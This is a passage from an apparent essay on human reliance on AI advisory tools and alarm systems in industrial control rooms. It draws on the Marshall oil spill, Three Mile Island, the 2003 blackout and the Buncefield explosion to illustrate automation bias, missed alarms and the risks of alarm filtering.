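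The advice was sometimes wrong at first. When the main nitrogen supply failed, the system first diagnosed a fault in the automatic control. About ten seconds later the flow was still low, so the system changed its diagnosis and recommended the backup supply. For the third fault, it first recommended manual control of the cooling water, which did not help, and then recommended calling the supervisor.

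These cases are the closest the experiment comes to testing wrong advice, but they are a weak test because the system corrected itself each time. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also do not report separately how people responded to the first recommendation. Earlier experiments on automation bias used aids that stayed wrong, which is what happens when an advisory tool cannot detect the problem. The alarm filter in groups 2 to 4 removed only non-critical alarms.

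The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people follow wrong AI advice, or how often they notice an unsafe state when the AI and the alarms are both silent. For the earlier break-even calculation, it helps estimate how much a tool improves the response to ordinary disturbances, but not how often dangerous advice gets through or what happens to the next alarm. It also doesn't show that lower awareness makes people miss anything.

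The same simulator could supply some of these numbers. The system's fault list, as Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe it, covers failures of the nitrogen control and supply but not of the flow meter. If the meter wrongly read low, the system might well diagnose a failed control and recommend more nitrogen, which would raise the pressure in a healthy tank. The researchers could give some participants this false reading and switch off the high-pressure alarm for half of them. The tank's pressure display would still be correct, so participants could notice the problem by checking it.

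Such a study would need more people. If 10 per cent of participants without the AI and 30 per cent of those with it missed the rising pressure, the researchers would need about 60 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The participants would ideally be experienced operators, since students, as Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge, have never worked in a control room. Research in the nuclear industry suggests that such operators can be recruited. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment to model and predict situation awareness, in which 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, worked in teams of two or three on a simulated rupture of a steam generator tube. Besides SART, the researchers used SAGAT, a method that normally pauses a simulation, asks people about its state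 and checks their answers. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, SAGAT would show whether people with the AI really knew less about the tank or only felt less sure of it.

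## Accidents in which operators were steered by a wrong interpretation

In the oil pipeline rupture at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010 and the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, trained staff in a working control room acted for hours on a wrong explanation of what their instruments showed. Official investigators later pieced together what the staff had believed and why. Neither accident involved machine learning, but both show how people behaved during a real emergency, which the simulator experiments could not.

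### Marshall: a rupture mistaken for a gap in the oil

Staff in Edmonton, Alberta, remotely controlled Line 6B, a 30-inch pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge. It ran 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. On 25 July 2010, at 5:58 p.m. Michigan time, the pipe split open just beyond the Marshall pumping station while an operator was completing a planned shutdown. The control centre did not find out for more than 17 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), reconstructs those hours from alarm records, transcripts of conversations and interviews.

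#### The software and its analyst

Enbridge's leak-detection software, the Material Balance System, calculated the flow and pressure to expect in each part of the line and compared them with the meter readings. In simplified form, it looked for

missing oil = oil pumped in − oil delivered − increase in the oil held in the pipe.

If too much oil was missing, an alarm sounded. A "5-minute" alarm indicated the largest leaks, a "20-minute" alarm smaller ones and a "2-hour" alarm the smallest.

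The calculation assumes that liquid fills the pipe. If the pressure drops too low, some oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid, which engineers call column separation. Oil pumped in afterwards fills the gap before any comes out at the far end, so for a while oil seems to be missing although none has leaked. The software could not reliably distinguish this from a rupture, because oil escaping through a hole also leaves a gap.

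Enbridge therefore had an analyst on each shift to interpret the alarms. The analyst could not start or stop a pump and was outside the operators' chain of command. If the software showed vapour in the line, the analyst was supposed to follow a flowchart and report that the software was unreliable, leaving the operator to decide whether to start the line. But the control room's procedures led staff to expect a verdict of "valid" or "false". A verdict of "false" rules out a leak, whereas a report that the software is unreliable does not.

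#### Two restarts

When the pipe broke, the pressure at Marshall collapsed and the station shut down automatically. A 5-minute leak alarm followed within five minutes. All three events were on Enbridge's list of leak signs, and three signs were enough to require emergency notifications. The analyst attributed the alarm to column separation. It soon cleared by itself, as such alarms do once the oil stops flowing, and the operators stopped worrying about the low pressure.

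The night operator and a shift leader later said that nobody had told them about the alarm. At 4:04 a.m. the operator restarted the line as planned, and the leak alarms returned eight minutes later. The night analyst also diagnosed column separation.

In 1991, Enbridge's Edmonton staff mistook a rupture in Minnesota for column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then required operators to shut a line down if they could not explain an abnormal condition within ten minutes. On the night of the Marshall spill, a shift leader instead used a draft procedure for starting a line with known column separation. Under that procedure, the ten minutes began only after the estimated time needed to fill the gap, so assuming column separation suspended the rule that was meant to protect against such mistakes.

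After nearly an hour, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons. Another Enbridge procedure told staff to treat a discrepancy of more than 10 per cent as a confirmed leak. The operator said that either the line had drained or it was leaking, and the shift leader had him stop pumping.

At 6:35 a.m. the shift leader phoned the on-call supervisor and added the analyst to the call. The supervisor said they could either call it a leak or call it column separation and try again. The analyst said the alarms were false and suggested more pumping power. The Sarnia terminal operator told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with the analyst and both shift leaders, and that the analyst had dismissed it. The second restart ran from 7:20 to 7:52 a.m., and the night operator said as his shift ended that "something about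 this feels wrong."

| Time | What the instruments showed | Interpretation offered | What the staff did | Barrier lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July, 5:58 p.m. | Pressure collapse, station shutdown, leak alarm | Column separation and effects of the shutdown | Left the line shut but reported no leak | Leak detection |
| 26 July, 4:04 a.m. | Almost no pressure beyond Marshall, repeated leak alarms, missing oil | Column separation in a drained line | Pumped for an hour | Ten-minute limit |
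| 7:20 a.m. | The same signs again | False alarms; more pumping needed | Pumped for half an hour | Supervisor's check |
| 10:16 a.m. | The pressure drop in the previous day's records | Computer or instrument fault | Sent nobody to look | Inspection on site |

The last row is about a regional manager. A shift leader asked him whether to send someone to walk the line, and he thought not, because "we haven't had any phone calls". Residents had been reporting a strong smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but they had called the local emergency number. The manager also approved a third restart. Before it began, a gas company worker called at 11:17 a.m. to report oil running into a creek. Enbridge closed the valves on either side of the break within minutes.

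The pipeline released an estimated 843,444 gallons (about 3.2 million litres). Staff had pumped 683,436 gallons of that, or 81 per cent, into the broken pipe during the two restarts. Without the restarts, the rupture would probably have spilled roughly 160,000 gallons, so the wrong interpretation made the spill about five times as large. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

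#### The likeliest explanation was not enough

The first diagnosis, column separation, was more reasonable than it seems in hindsight. The night analyst said that three out of five calls in a typical shift turned out to be column separation. In 2010, analysts took an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls per 12-hour shift, or about 1,200 to 3,100 a year. Few of the staff had experienced a rupture.

Some invented numbers show how this history should have affected their judgement. Suppose that one leak alarm in 1,000 comes from a rupture and all the others from column separation. Suppose also that an hour of pumping with almost no pressure and most of the oil missing happens in 90 per cent of ruptures but only 1 per cent of column separations. The odds of a rupture are then

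(1 ÷ 999) × (0.90 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.09,

or a probability of about 8 per cent. Column separation is still the likelier explanation by 11 to 1, but an 8 per cent chance of pumping oil into a wetland is far too high to justify another restart. The supervisor asked which explanation was right, when he needed to know whether anyone had ruled out the dangerous one. NTSB likewise criticised Enbridge's procedures for not ensuring that staff ruled out a leak first.

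The general history was also a poor guide to this stretch of pipe, because column separation usually occurs where a line changes height and the ground near Marshall is fairly flat. Line 6B had produced only three alarms attributed to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall.

### Three Mile Island: an automatic barrier that people turned down

At Three Mile Island, high-pressure water carried heat away from the reactor core. A connected tank, the pressurizer, kept the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above the water. Early on 28 March 1979, a malfunction raised the pressure, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened as designed. The valve then failed to close, and the reactor began losing cooling water.

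*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the emergency injection system came on automatically and pumped water into the reactor at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators then cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. If they had left the system alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

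Their reasons made sense given what they could see and what they had learned:

- A light on the panel seemed to show that the relief valve had closed. In reality it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.
- The water level in the pressurizer was high, which in normal operation meant that the reactor had plenty of water. But the falling pressure had let water elsewhere in the system turn to steam, which pushed water up into the pressurizer. The gauge was probably correct about the pressurizer, but it did not measure the water covering the core.
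- Training had conditioned the operators to keep the pressurizer at its specified level and avoid "going solid", which means filling the system with water until no steam cushion is left.

According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a local group's account, about 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. Full injection would have supplied three times that much, while the reduced flow supplied less than a third. (This is only a rough comparison, because the leak rate changes with the pressure.)

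| What the instruments showed | Interpretation | What the operators did | Barrier lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light indicating that the close signal had been sent | The relief valve is shut | Left the backup valve behind it open for over two hours | Isolation of the leak |
| High water level in the pressurizer | The system has too much water | Cut emergency injection to under a tenth | Emergency cooling |
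| Falling pressure, among more than 100 alarms | No recognition of a leak | Did not restore full injection in time | Detection by the operators |

The control room made the third problem worse. Some key indicators were on the back of the panel, and the alarm printer fell more than two hours behind. The operators could see the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but no display showed that water under those conditions was boiling.

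#### Starting by itself is not the same as staying on

The injection system was an automatic barrier in the usual sense. It detected the need for water and started without anyone's help, so a wrong belief in the control room could not have prevented it from starting. But once it was running, the operators could turn it down whenever they thought it unnecessary. In terms of the earlier definition, emergency cooling was much more likely to fail once they had misread the plant.

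The example reactor shows how much this can matter. In the earlier calculation, a misled operator and a trip that failed once in a hundred demands gave 0.0005 accidents a year. Suppose that the operator could also reopen the feed valve after a trip, and that one misled operator in ten did so. The probability of losing the trip's protection would rise to

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.11,

and the frequency to about 0.0055 accidents a year, or one in 180 years instead of one in 2,000. The better the equipment, the more the operator's power to override it dominates the result.

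Giving the operator no credit in a risk calculation is therefore not the most cautious assumption, because a person who can override a barrier can make matters worse than if the control room were empty. Nuclear regulators once thought otherwise. Roger Mattson, a safety director at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told the President's Commission that the prevailing view had been that "the operator was a force for good", so leaving him out of the analysis seemed conservative.

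Locking operators out would create a different risk, since they may need to stop a system that has started unnecessarily. Whether to lock them out also depends on how fast an accident develops. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, in which equipment has to act before people can. A small leak develops slowly enough for operators to intervene, whether helpfully or wrongly.

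### How far the comparison with AI advice holds

The Marshall accident fits the engineering argument about AI advice quite closely. The analyst, like an advisory tool, could not operate the pumps himself. Operators acted on his explanation using equipment that worked properly, and the people who accepted the explanation were also the ones who were supposed to notice a leak. The NTSB says he became the "de facto team leader" because his explanation shaped how the others saw the line and what they did. Withholding authority from an adviser evidently does little good if the people who have it defer to the adviser's expertise.

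The explanation also made later evidence seem harmless. Column separation could produce low pressure, missing oil and repeated alarms, so new warnings did not make the staff reconsider their diagnosis. An AI diagnosis could also make a later alarm seem harmless, particularly if the tool had usually been right before.

The software at Marshall correctly raised leak alarms, but a human expert called them false. The accident is a poor example of automation bias because the staff trusted the expert over both the software and the pressure readings.

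A better diagnostic tool might have prevented the restarts. The American Petroleum Institute's guidance on leak detection, which NTSB quotes, describes automatic evaluation of an alarm's cause as a desirable feature. Whether machine learning would have helped depends on its design. A model trained on Enbridge's alarm history would have had many examples of column separation and hardly any of ruptures, so it might well have given the same answer as the analyst. A tool that weighed each possible cause by its consequences, as the influence diagram in the formaldehyde experiment did, would have been more likely to recommend leaving the pumps off.

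Colleagues could also have asked the analyst what would change his mind, a question that only some software can answer. But being able to ask did not help much in Edmonton, where the doubters lacked the authority or confidence to insist. Two analysts, one with 20 years' experience as an operator and the other with none, gave the same explanation on successive shifts. They used the same software and procedures, so the second opinion was hardly independent of the first. The problem would be worse if several plants used copies of one model.

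Three Mile Island is a weaker parallel because nobody advised the operators to cut the cooling. Their wrong interpretation came from instruments, procedures and training. The accident is good evidence that a wrong interpretation can lead operators to defeat an automatic barrier, but it doesn't show how often software would cause such errors. The most relevant lesson for advisory tools comes from the valve's indicator light, which showed that the valve had been commanded to close when the operators needed to know whether it had closed. A screen that displayed "feed reduced" when someone had only accepted a recommendation to reduce it would repeat the mistake.

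In both accidents the original fault was mechanical, and the wrong interpretation made the consequences far worse. On the example reactor, AI advice can create the unsafe state and then delay its discovery. Neither investigation covers a complete accident of that kind.

### Hindsight and selection

Investigators can easily pick out the important signs because they know how the accident ended. At Marshall, the night shift also had a pumping station out of service with its valves closed, leak-detection software that did not yet reflect this closure, and a valve elsewhere that had lost communication. Each gave the shift another reason to think strange readings were harmless. At Three Mile Island, the signs that now seem decisive appeared amid more than 100 alarms.

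Statements made before anyone knew the outcome are the best protection against hindsight bias, and both cases include them. The night operator at Marshall mentioned a leak during the first restart. In the Three Mile Island case, the warning followed an incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the injection system. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned in a memorandum that the same error at full power could uncover the core. The company issued no new instructions to operators.

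The Commission's conclusion that an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable" is harder to separate from hindsight, because one accident cannot establish inevitability. Estimates in a 1974 reactor safety study gave the conclusion some separate support. They implied that such an accident should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had accumulated by the time of the accident.

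The selection of cases is a more serious limit for estimating risk. Investigators study the alarms that preceded a disaster, and they don't write long reports on cases where an analyst correctly identified column separation and avoided a needless shutdown. The Marshall report gives the approximate number of calls, but not how often the analysts were right or how many leaks they caught. The Commission did not count how often operators were right to turn off a safety system. Neither report therefore provides the numbers missing from the break-even calculation, such as how often people follow dangerous advice or miss the next alarm.

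Similar incidents make it less likely that these were freak events. Enbridge staff had made nearly the same mistake in 1991, and crews at two nuclear plants cut back emergency injection in response to a rising water level. The NTSB safety alert *Pipeline Safety Management Systems* describes a more recent case off Huntington Beach, California. An anchor had damaged an underwater pipeline, and in October 2021 its operators spent 14 hours troubleshooting after the first leak alarm before they shut the line down for the last time. These cases, too, are known because something went wrong, so they show that the pattern recurs but not how often.

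Accident reports also leave room to disagree about causes even when the facts are clear. Other investigators blamed Three Mile Island on "operator error". The Commission agreed that the accident would have been a minor incident if operators had left the emergency cooling on, but considered poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and ignored warnings more fundamental. The NTSB's formal statement of cause for Marshall lists unrepaired cracks, inadequate training of control-room staff and weak public awareness, and mentions neither the leak-detection software nor the analyst. The evidence for treating Marshall as a warning about advice comes from the detailed narrative, which could also support the argument that better training would have been enough.

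## Accidents in which the alarm never came

At Marshall and Three Mile Island, people explained away the alarms they received. In the North American blackout of 2003 and the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, the most important alarms never sounded. Neither control room used AI, but the two investigations show how operators interpret a lack of alarms and how alarms that seem separate can fail together.

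### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimated costs there range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to northern Ohio and the utility FirstEnergy.

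When a high-voltage line touches a tree, it short-circuits and disconnects automatically. Its power shifts to the remaining lines, which heat up and sag closer to whatever is below them. Operators can stop this sequence by cutting off some customers, but only if they know that lines have disconnected.

#### How the alarms stopped

FirstEnergy's control system collected measurements from across its grid and raised an alarm when equipment changed state or passed a limit. The last valid alarm arrived at 2:14 p.m. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), two programs had gained write access to the same data at the same moment. This corrupted the data, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

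Engineers from GE Energy, which supplied the product, and others needed about eight weeks to find the fault, which could occur only within a window of milliseconds. The product had run for more than three million hours without showing it, but by the e⁻³ rule used earlier for advisory tools, that record is still compatible with one failure in a million hours. At that rate, one utility would see the fault about once in 114 years, but the 100 or more utilities that used the product would together see it nearly once a year.

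Unprocessed events piled up, and the main server failed at 2:41 p.m. A backup server took over as designed, but it also took over the stalled alarm program and failed 13 minutes later. The backup protected against broken hardware but offered almost no independent protection against a fault transferred from the main server.

The servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the control room. The staff restarted the main server at 3:08 p.m., and its diagnostics showed every program running. The alarm program was running but still produced no alarms, and nobody asked the operators whether they were receiving any. The system had no way to warn that its alarms had failed.

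Most of the grid data remained correct throughout, and the operators could have found the missing lines by searching their displays if they had known to look. At times the displays took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew flat traces at the last recorded value, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

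#### What the operators took the silence to mean

At 2:32 p.m. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, phoned about a shared line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had seen no sign of it. AEP called again at 3:19 with confirmation from equipment at the site, and the operator replied that he saw no problem because he had no alarms. A minute later, FirstEnergy's lack of alarms led AEP to treat its own evidence as a "fluke", although the instruments were working.

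Some invented figures show when the operators should have changed their minds. Suppose that on a given afternoon the chance of losing a line is 1 in 10, the chance that the alarm system is dead is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that a neighbour mistakenly reports a lost line is also 1 in 1,000. After one call and no alarm, the two explanations compare as follows:

mistaken call, no line lost: 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009

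line lost, alarms dead: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.

A mistaken call is nine times as likely as failed alarms, so dismissing the call is understandable. If a second caller reports the loss from separate evidence, and we assume that anyone placed to notice a real loss would report it, the probability of a mistake falls to 0.0000009, because both callers would have to be wrong. Failed alarms are then more than 100 times as likely as two mistakes.

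FirstEnergy's alarm software had also failed before, and one employee told investigators that such failures were not unusual. If the software was down on one afternoon in 100, the first call alone would make the two explanations about equally likely.

The operators rarely shared what they heard with each other. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall from the others. As power plants and other control centres phoned in, one operator decided it must be "somebody else's problem" because his screen showed nothing. At 3:42 p.m. an operator finally told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating.

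#### The coordinator's analysis tool

A regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), also monitored FirstEnergy's grid. It used a state estimator, a program that combines incomplete measurements with a model of the network to calculate voltages and power flows throughout the grid. A second program then calculated what would happen if another line or generator failed. Both programs were advisory, because neither could operate equipment.

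A state estimator needs correct data on which lines are in service. Suppose two identical lines run side by side and one has disconnected. The meters show 600 megawatts on one and nothing on the other. If the model still includes both, the flows it calculates for them will always be equal, so no set of voltages will reproduce the readings.

Missing line data stopped MISO's estimator in this way twice. At about 12:15 p.m. it produced an unusable result because nobody had updated its model to show that a line was disconnected. An analyst fixed this by 1 p.m. While working on it, he had switched off the estimator's automatic runs, which were set for every five minutes, and he forgot to switch them back on before he went to lunch.

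Staff found the omission at about 2:40 p.m. By then a second line, outside MISO's area, had disconnected, and the estimator failed again. An operator wrongly said that this line was in service, which delayed MISO by another 20 minutes.

| Time | On the grid | At FirstEnergy | At MISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 p.m. | Normal summer load | Alarms working | State estimator gives an unusable result |
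| 1:31 p.m. | A generator near Cleveland shuts down | Operators seek voltage support | Automatic runs still switched off |
| 2:14 p.m. | Voltages sagging | Last valid alarm | Automatic runs still switched off |
| 3:05 p.m. | First major line hits a tree | No alarm | Estimator failing |
| 3:32 p.m. | Second major line hits a tree | No alarm | Overload alarm; MISO phones FirstEnergy |
| 3:41 p.m. | Third major line disconnects for good | Operator reports computer trouble a minute later | Analysis works again |
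| 4:06 p.m. | A fourth line disconnects and the blackout spreads | No emergency declared | Tools back in automatic use for two minutes |

Users of MISO's estimator could see that it had not reached a solution. But another MISO tool was still calculating with the first lost line in service, so it predicted no overload if the second line failed. For someone deciding whether to act, that outdated prediction was more dangerous than no prediction.

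#### Whether working alarms would have been enough

The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load. The company had no automatic scheme for making such a cut, and its operators had never practised a major emergency on a simulator. Even after they learned that the alarms had failed, they did not declare an emergency.

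The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) argued in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that the causes were human and organisational, and gave "the alarm processor failed" as an example of an explanation to reject. This is fair as a judgement of responsibility, since people had chosen to run the system without a check on its alarms. But the alarm failure does explain why the operators did not know about the lost lines for most of an hour. It is much less certain whether they would have cut off enough customers in time if they had known.

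### Buncefield: three alarms on one gauge

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Buncefield's Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge displayed the petrol level on a screen in the control room. Three alarms relied on the same gauge: one that the supervisor could set, a "high" alarm and a "high-high" alarm. A separate switch, set above these alarm levels, should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded its own alarm.

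The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the report of a joint investigation by HSE and the Environment Agency, describes what happened next. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck below all three alarm limits while the tank kept filling. The switch did not work either. At 5:37 petrol began spilling from vents in the tank's roof and formed a cloud about 360 metres across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

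The explosion injured more than 40 people, though nobody died, and the fire lasted five days. Courts later convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

The supervisors had two and a half hours to notice that the level reading had stopped rising. About 1.4 million litres entered the tank in that time, at 550 cubic metres an hour, filling nearly a quarter of its capacity. But the screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and Tank 912's window was at or near the back of the stack.

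Multiplying the flow rate by the time would have exposed the error, but the supervisors had no flow reading for that pipeline. They could estimate the flow only from how fast the tank was filling, and for that they needed the gauge that had stuck.

#### Independence on paper and in fact

On paper, the tank had three alarms and a shutdown switch. If each alarm failed independently once in ten demands, all three would fail together once in a thousand. But the alarms shared a gauge, so one fault in it silenced all three, and they should have been credited as no more than a single alarm.

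The switch was technically independent of the gauge, since it was designed to trip when the tank's floating lid lifted a weight, whatever the gauge showed. Its failure had a separate cause, which involved a padlock.

Maintenance staff tested the switch by moving a lever, and a padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could drop and disable the switch. The earlier formula for hidden faults assumes that each test leaves the equipment working, but at Buncefield a test could leave the switch disabled.

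However, the two devices depended on some of the same people. Motherwell installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers failed to follow up faults in either. The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, a rate of about 50 times a year. Analysts may assume that an ordinary control function fails once in ten years. Most of the 14 failures did no harm, but they were ample warning that the level display was unreliable.

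The Competent Authority also found that each device increased reliance on the other, because the gauge was unreliable and the switch was frequently disabled. A wiring diagram would not show this dependence.

The supervisors also relied on the alarms to control filling. They sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm, and occasionally the "high-high" alarm too. Once staff use an alarm as the normal signal to stop filling, it is part of the control function. The accident then starts when the alarm fails to sound, so a risk analysis cannot also count the alarm as protection against that accident.

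The screen had an emergency stop button as well, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know that.

Ordinary software could have exposed the stuck gauge. The Competent Authority reported that later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm if the level did not match the filling data. The depot already had a similar function but had apparently not set it up correctly for Tank 912, according to an account published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*, the independent Major Incident Investigation Board most emphasized high-integrity systems that prevent fuel from escaping the tank.

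### Four kinds of silence

Amazu and colleagues point out that operators of highly automated plants may have little to do until the automation fails and an alarm sounds, when their role suddenly becomes critical. If no alarm sounds, nothing alerts them to the problem. There are four possible reasons an alarm doesn't sound, and each needs a different check.

| Cause of the silence | Example | What the operator sees | What could reveal the problem |
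|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm system is dead | FirstEnergy's stalled software | No new alarms | A test signal, or a call from outside |
| The sensor is wrong | Buncefield's stuck gauge | A plausible, steady reading | A separate measurement of level or flow |
| The condition lies within alarm limits | The example reactor's hot spot | Correct, normal readings | A sensor elsewhere, or a heat balance |
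| The alarm was suppressed or ranked low | MISO's overlooked line loss | Other, more prominent information | The full alarm list |

Recent designs also raise no alarm while conditions stay within limits. *OperAItor* (2026) describes language-model agents running a simulated chemical plant, where alarms still activate only when a reading crosses a set threshold.

In Ohio, the first major line was carrying 44 per cent of its rated load when it hit a tree, and the second was carrying 88 per cent, so a working overload alarm would not have warned of either contact. An alarm on the lines' status could have reported each loss only after it happened.

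**Low ranking** can cause operators to miss an alarm that the system has correctly raised. When FirstEnergy's first major line disconnected, MISO received signals that switches had opened. The alarms did not name the line, so operators had to look up which line each switch belonged to. MISO staff discovered the loss that evening, when they reviewed the log.

Some plants delay low-priority alarms by design. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a cooling plant for a physics experiment. The plant remotely notifies its experts of critical alarms immediately, at any hour, but holds notices of non-critical nighttime alarms until business hours. This spares people needless calls, as long as someone has classified each alarm correctly.

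### What an AI filter could add to the silence

Software that filters or ranks alarms most directly affects the last cause in the table, because its purpose is to hide or demote alarms. *AlertGuardian* (2026), built for cloud computing, removes alerts that it classifies as noise and then has a language model summarise the rest. Similar tools exist for plants, but there is little evidence on what they hide, so the risks described here are mostly inferences from how the software works.

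Many low-priority plant alarms are the earliest signs of worn equipment or a drifting process, according to XMPro, which sells software for grouping and ranking them. The software is meant to make these signs more prominent, but a tool that ranked alarms only by their immediate consequences would make them less prominent.

An alarm's frequency and timing may also reveal equipment trouble that needs a specialist, according to the *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator's control room. Sticking once would have been a nuisance, but the gauge at Buncefield stuck 14 times in just over three months, which was a warning. A filter that merged repeated alarms without showing the count would hide that repetition.

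Training data might make this worse. If a model learned which alarms matter from how staff had responded to them, it would have learned from the supervisors at Buncefield that the "high" alarm didn't need an immediate response.

An AI filter can also contribute to the first cause, a dead alarm system. A stalled filter between the alarm system and the operator looks the same as one that has found nothing important, because the model may give no sign that it has failed. An AI assistant that relied only on the alarm list would not have helped FirstEnergy either, because new alarms had stopped appearing on the list.

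Learned alarm limits could let a dangerous condition develop further without setting off an alarm. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) proposes using deep learning to set the limits, which earlier work on alarms in such networks had treated as fixed. Suppose an engineer applied the idea to the cooling-water valve on the example reactor, and set the limit 5 percentage points above the highest opening of the past 30 days. Fouling causes the valve to open by 0.2 points a day, starting from 60 per cent. Each day's reading is only 0.2 points above the last, so the alarm never sounds, even when the valve is fully open. An alarm with a fixed limit of 85 per cent would have sounded after 125 days.

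This rule is deliberately crude. A better one would check for slow trends, but someone would still have to decide which slow changes count as normal.

When a sensor is wrong, AI could well make a missed alarm less likely by noticing readings that do not fit together. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a language-model agent that raises its own alarms about industrial equipment. It produced meaningful alarms 75 per cent of the time on one dataset. In 20 further tests on mostly healthy signals, it raised one false alarm and one redundant one. These results are promising for a prototype, but one false alarm in 20 tests is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 per cent.

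### Alarm floods

Too many alarms can also keep operators from detecting a problem. Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* warns that operators who face dozens or hundreds of alarms at once may respond late to critical ones or miss them. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) lists poor alarm design and prioritisation among the causes of an explosion at a Texaco refinery. It also reports a recommended split of 5 per cent emergency, 15 per cent high-priority and 80 per cent low-priority alarms.

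Engineers had several remedies for alarm floods before the current AI tools. *Optimization paper production through digitalization by developing an assistance system* (2022) describes grouping related alarms, tracing a flood to its root cause and looking for familiar sequences in past records. Most of these methods come from the chemical industry. But the problem has persisted, and in June 2026 the trade magazine *Chemical Processing* asked why control rooms were "drowning in noise".

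Emerson (2026) reports that its alarm-management software cut the number of alarms at a refinery in Romania by more than 95 per cent. In a separate account, Emerson says the number fell from more than two million a month to fewer than 50,000, which leaves about 3.5 alarms per operator every ten minutes. Before the reduction, when there were about forty times as many, each operator would have received about 140 every ten minutes, or one every four seconds, which is too many for anyone to give each a considered response.

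These are a supplier's own figures, and the release does not mention machine learning. They count the alarms removed but do not show whether any of them mattered. If one in 100,000 of the removed alarms had needed a response, the refinery would have lost about 20 useful alarms a month, though the operators might well have missed those 20 anyway among two million.

A simple comparison shows when filtering helps. Let a be the chance that an operator notices an important alarm in the full list, f the chance that the filter keeps it, and b the chance that the operator notices it in the shorter list. The filter improves detection if

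f × b > a.

Suppose the filter hides one important alarm in ten, so f is 0.9, and that b is also 0.9. The operator then notices 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of important alarms. During a flood, when a might be only 0.4, the filter roughly doubles the operator's chance of noticing an important alarm. In a quiet hour, when the full list is short and a is already 0.9, the same filter lowers that chance from 90 to 81 per cent.

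The alarm filter in the formaldehyde experiment helped during an alarm flood, but Amazu and colleagues knew which alarms in their simulation were critical. On a real plant, f is hardest to measure for rare emergencies.

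## What is known from AI advisory tools in use

Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, has followed the petroleum industry's digital projects since 2018 through audits, meetings and commissioned studies. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), all of Havtil, described what the agency had seen by mid-2025. They expected most AI systems under development to be decision-support tools, so much of their account concerns advice that a person has to act on.

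### What the regulator saw

Developers, managers and sales staff told Havtil that their systems would be safe because a person would always be there to notice a failure and step in. According to Lootz and colleagues, many seemed unaware of research showing that people monitor automation poorly over long periods. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, an interview based on their paper, describes this as overconfidence in human monitoring.

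Some projects included representatives of future users, but these people sometimes joined late or looked mainly at normal operations rather than at how the system would perform in an accident. Projects often left out safety delegates, who represent the workforce on safety matters, and seldom involved specialists in human performance.

Companies also tended to assess one system at a time, with one imaginary user, although a real control room has several people and many systems. Suppose the example reactor had an alarm-ranking tool as well as its feed-rate tool. The team assessing the feed-rate tool might assume that the operator will see the temperature alarm if the advice is wrong. The team assessing the ranking tool might assume that an operator who has just raised the feed will be watching the temperature anyway. Both assessments could look sound, yet an operator who trusted the feed-rate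 advice might never see an alarm that the ranking tool had put at the bottom of its list.

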